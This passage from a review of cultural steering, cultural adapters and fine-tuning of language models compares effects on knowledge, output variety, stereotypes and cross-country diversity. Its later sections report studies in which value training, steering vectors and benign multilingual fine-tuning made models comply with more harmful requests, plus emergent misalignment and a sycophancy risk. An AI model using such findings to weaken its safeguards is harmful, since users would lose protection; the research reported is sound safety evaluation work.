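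The choice of layer may also matter. Han and colleagues compared their local vectors with vectors that steer a model towards English, and found that the two were closer to perpendicular in the deeper layers, where cultural steering also worked best. Adding a local vector there should therefore interfere less with whatever the English direction carries. Steering at a deep layer could still cause losses, since Veselovsky and colleagues measured theirs at a layer that worked well for steering.

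The best evidence on how adapters affect knowledge comes from Adilazuarda and colleagues, who found a small average loss on MMLU after training adapters for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on survey data. The American adapter lost as much as the average adapter, so moving away from an American default can't fully explain the loss here either. The researchers also trained a second set of adapters on survey data translated into each culture's language. The American data were already in English, so translation should have made no difference to the American adapter, but it scored 49.2 instead of 42.8.

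One adapter's score can vary by 6 points between training runs, unless the two English datasets differed in some other way. The average is more reliable. In both sets, eight of the ten adapters scored below the original model, so a small general loss is likely. The differences between cultures are too noisy to interpret.

### Variety and stereotypes in written answers

Naming a country gives a model local subjects to write about, but it may write about the same ones every time. To measure this, Veselovsky and colleagues generated 30 versions each of 24 pieces of writing, such as a bedtime story and a letter from a pirate. They converted the texts into vectors with an OpenAI embedding model and calculated the average cosine similarity between versions of the same piece, which is higher when the texts are more alike.

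| Language | No country named | Country named | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.367 | 0.400 | 0.359 |
| English | 0.285 | 0.339 | 0.286 |
| French | 0.341 | 0.374 | 0.352 |
| Russian | 0.265 | 0.312 | 0.283 |
| Turkish | 0.396 | 0.434 | 0.411 |

In all five languages, steering kept the texts more varied than naming the country did. In Turkish, naming the country raised the similarity by 0.038 and steering raised it by 0.015. The English result is less certain, because another table in the paper gives 0.297 instead of 0.339 for prompts that name the United States. The lower figure would shrink steering's advantage in English from 0.053 to 0.011.

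Steering may preserve variety partly because it changes the output less than prompting does. These vectors recovered only some of the local answers that naming the country produced, and stories that steering doesn't change stay as varied as before. A fairer test would adjust the steering strength until readers found the steered and prompted stories equally Turkish, then compare their variety.

The loss of variety from prompting may also shrink in stronger models. Naming the country raised the average similarity from 0.337 to 0.368 in Gemma 2 9B, but only from 0.317 to 0.324 in GPT-4o, a change about the size of the standard error. Veselovsky and colleagues tested steering only on Gemma.

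They also had GPT-4o compare pairs of texts for stereotypes and for faithfulness to the culture, with ties allowed. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o chose each kind of text.

| Language | More stereotyped: country named | More stereotyped: steered | More faithful: country named | More faithful: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 12.5 | 11.4 | 18.3 | 45.6 |
| English | 40.3 | 15.6 | 14.7 | 16.4 |
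| French | 19.2 | 26.7 | 16.9 | 30.6 |
| Russian | 15.8 | 8.9 | 20.6 | 25.0 |
| Turkish | 22.2 | 10.3 | 26.7 | 20.0 |

Steering did worse on stereotypes only in French and on faithfulness only in Turkish, but most of the differences are within the margins of error. Two results are clear. Naming the United States made English texts more stereotyped than steering did, and steering made Bengali texts more faithful. Veselovsky and colleagues didn't ask people from these cultures to rate the texts, but recommend doing so. Bangladeshi readers, for example, might disagree with GPT-4o about a vector that led the model to answer with an Indian classical dance when asked for a traditional one.

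GPT-4o also judged the steered texts more fluent in every language, by 49% to 36% in French and 89% to 11% in Bengali. This is hard to reconcile with *YaPO*, where averaged vectors made written answers worse. However, *YaPO* used different models and vectors, and its judges compared each answer with a reference answer instead of rating its fluency.

### Fine-tuning and differences between countries

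Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, tested whether fine-tuned models still give different answers for people from different countries. They used 31 World Values Survey questions, 14 countries and six models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. In each prompt, they gave the model a real respondent's country, region, age, sex, education, social class and marital status, and asked it to choose an answer from that person's perspective. They fine-tuned each model once on data from all 14 countries, so they did not test separate adapters.

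To compare two answers to a question with ordered options, they calculate

similarity = 1 − |y₁ − y₂| / (number of options − 1)

If the Nigerian persona chooses option 1 of 4 and the Russian persona chooses option 3, the similarity of their answers is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. If the options have no order, the similarity is 1 when the answers match and 0 when they don't. Alignment is the average similarity between the model's answers and those of the people it is asked to imitate. Diversity is 1 minus the average similarity between its answers for personas from different countries. The paper multiplies both by 100.

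Fine-tuning raised alignment by 1.7 to 11.9 points, depending on the model and whether the data included the United States and Australia. It lowered diversity in every case. Real people from different countries scored 37.9 on diversity.

| Model | Diversity before | After training on all 14 countries | After training without the US and Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
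| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

After training, the models used an average of 1.1 to 1.7 different answers per question, compared with 2.1 to 2.7 before training and 3.6 among people. On religious attendance, the trained models mostly gave the most common human answer, which 39% of people chose. One version of Qwen3 instead favoured an answer that 6% of people chose.

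A model can easily raise alignment by giving everyone the most common answer, but this doesn't explain every result. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 54% of people said "somewhat", while nearly all the trained models always said "not very much". Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models choose a cautious middle option because it is close to many people's answers. But always answering "somewhat" would have scored higher on their measure. The training sample may have contributed, since they aimed for variety when selecting 20 people per country, and the resulting sample might not match the population.

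The decline in diversity is large and consistent, but the test may exaggerate it because the models answered at temperature 0, which means they always gave their most probable answer. Suppose a model has learned that 55% of people in one country and 51% in another would choose "somewhat". It would answer "somewhat" for everyone in both countries and score zero for diversity on that question, even though its probabilities were accurate. Sun and colleagues compared probabilities instead, and found that full fine-tuning on survey answers brought Qwen3-8B closer to the spread of human answers. However, the untrained models also answered at temperature 0, so training did make the models' top answers more uniform.

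The human score also overstates cultural differences, because it compares individuals from different countries, and much of their disagreement would exist between two people from the same country. Some of the diversity before training may have been random error, since the score counts any difference between answers as diversity. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a higher score isn't always more realistic.

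They also looked at the people the models represented worst. For the lowest-scoring group of Nigerians, training on all the countries lowered Qwen2.5's alignment from 51.5 to 37.6 but raised it in three of the other five models, so the harm is less consistent than the paper's text suggests. Alignment fell in all six models when training left out two rich Western countries, the US and Australia.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may reduce diversity by squeezing cultural information into a narrow part of the network. For every question, they recorded the 100 most active neurons in each layer of the original and trained models. In most cases, less than 10% of the original model's most active neurons were also among the trained model's. This shows that training reorganised the activity, but they note that it doesn't prove the reorganisation caused the loss of diversity.

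### Why the diversity scores can't be compared

It would be tempting to conclude from these results that steering costs little diversity and fine-tuning costs a great deal. The two papers measured different things:

| | Veselovsky and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they compared | 30 versions of the same text for one country | Answers for personas from different countries |
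| Kind of output | Free writing | Survey options |
| Temperature | 1 | 0 |
| Meaning of a higher score | Less diversity | More diversity |

A model that told every Turkish user the same Turkish story and every French user the same French story would score very badly on the first measure and well on the second. A model that wrote 30 varied stories but ignored the user's country would have the opposite result. Comparing the methods would require steering, prompting and fine-tuning separate copies of the same model and applying both measures to each.

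### Safety after training on single values

Researchers have studied safety mostly with values that aren't tied to a country. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained eight versions of Llama, OLMo and Mistral models on 15 values, one at a time, including empathy, honesty, creativity and deception. For each value, they took pairs of answers from existing preference datasets in which only one answer expressed it, and trained a rank-4 LoRA adapter to prefer that answer. They then gave the models 500 harmful instructions and had another model judge whether each response complied.

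Models trained on empathy, honesty, legality and privacy refused more often than the originals. Those trained on violence and deception refused less often, but training on creativity reduced refusals the most, so a value that sounds harmless can still make a model less safe. Training on each of the 15 values also made the models' language more humanlike, with more empathy and more validation of the user, which Arora and colleagues consider a risk for sycophancy.

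MMLU scores hardly changed in any of the eight models. TruthfulQA scores varied more, falling on average in the base models and rising in two of the three fully instruction-tuned ones.

The effects of training and prompting also can't be separated in the safety results, because the models had both an adapter and a system prompt with instructions to express the value. In the instruction-tuned OLMo model, the target value appeared in 3.9% of texts with training alone, 53.8% with the prompt alone and 56.4% with both. Much of the change in refusals may have come from the prompt, in which case prompting without an adapter would still carry the risk.

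Steering also risks making a model less safe. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) showed that a vector derived from narrow harmful training can cause harmful behaviour in unrelated areas. The paper also cites earlier work in which even random vectors made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. A vector for a Turkish or Vietnamese perspective is not derived from harmful training, but the result with random vectors suggests that it could still affect a model's safeguards.

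Neither Arora and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues tested national cultures. Traditional values such as obedience and respect for authority were not among the 15 values, so we can only guess whether steering towards a more traditional country makes a model more or less likely to refuse.

### Safety tests closer to culture

The closest tests concern language rather than cultural perspective. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 harmless training examples in English and translated them into eight other languages, including Hindi, Irish and Portuguese. They trained LoRA adapters on these examples for six models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, then tested the adapted models with 440 harmful requests in English and in the language of the training data.

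The effects on safety varied greatly by model and language. After training in Portuguese, Gemma 3 4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. In English, it generally complied with fewer after training in other languages, so an English safety test would have missed the problem. Llama 3.2 3B complied with more harmful requests in English after training in every language, but compliance in the training language rose for only about half of the languages. The smallest Qwen model mostly complied less, perhaps because training had damaged it.

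Changes in general ability didn't reliably predict changes in safety. Hawkins and colleagues used fairly strong training settings, but milder ones also changed the models' safety.

The examples had the same content in every language, so these results concern language rather than culture. They still matter for cultural adapters, which are often trained on local-language text. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) also cites research in which harmless training on a new language weakened a model's safety.

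*The Alignment Veto* (2025) comes closer to testing a national perspective. It compares the answers of 26 models with the values of people in the Middle East and North Africa. Switching from English to Arabic, Persian or Turkish made models refuse less often when they played a local person, but more often when they answered as an observer. The paper attributes this to safety training being mostly in English, which leaves models poor at judging risk in other languages. But the study measures how well models match people's values, and answering instead of refusing can improve that match, so it doesn't show that a Turkish persona makes a model more willing to help with something dangerous.

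*IndoSafety* (2025) tests models on safety questions for Indonesia. Sailor2, which was built for Southeast Asian languages, had the highest rate of unsafe answers. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that regional training made Sailor2 less safe. The researchers then trained a LoRA adapter on local safety examples and used Indonesian knowledge tests to check whether it had made the model forget anything. Developers of cultural adapters could also test both safety and retained knowledge. No published study appears to have measured how often a model complies with harmful requests before and after steering it towards a particular country or attaching a cultural adapter.

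### Gaps for adapters, routers and merged models

Researchers have mainly measured separate cultural adapters' academic knowledge and, for Agarwal and colleagues' models, how much of the difference between countries survives training. There seem to be no TruthfulQA results for these adapters and no tests of how varied their writing is within one culture.

Routed mixtures are harder to check. Sun and colleagues froze CuMA's base weights to preserve general reasoning, but two of the eight experts still act on every input, so the model's output can differ from the original's even on a maths problem. Each layer has 28 possible pairs of experts, so testing the safety of every combination is impractical. CultureManager's option of loading no adapter would protect performance on most academic questions, but not on cultural questions that also require truthful or safe answers.

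Evidence is scarcest for merged models. The global benchmarks that Cahyawijaya and colleagues used for their Southeast Asian merge don't cover truthfulness, variety or refusals. If training on each culture weakened a model's safeguards in the same way, merging the resulting models could preserve the damage, because merging keeps the weight changes they share.
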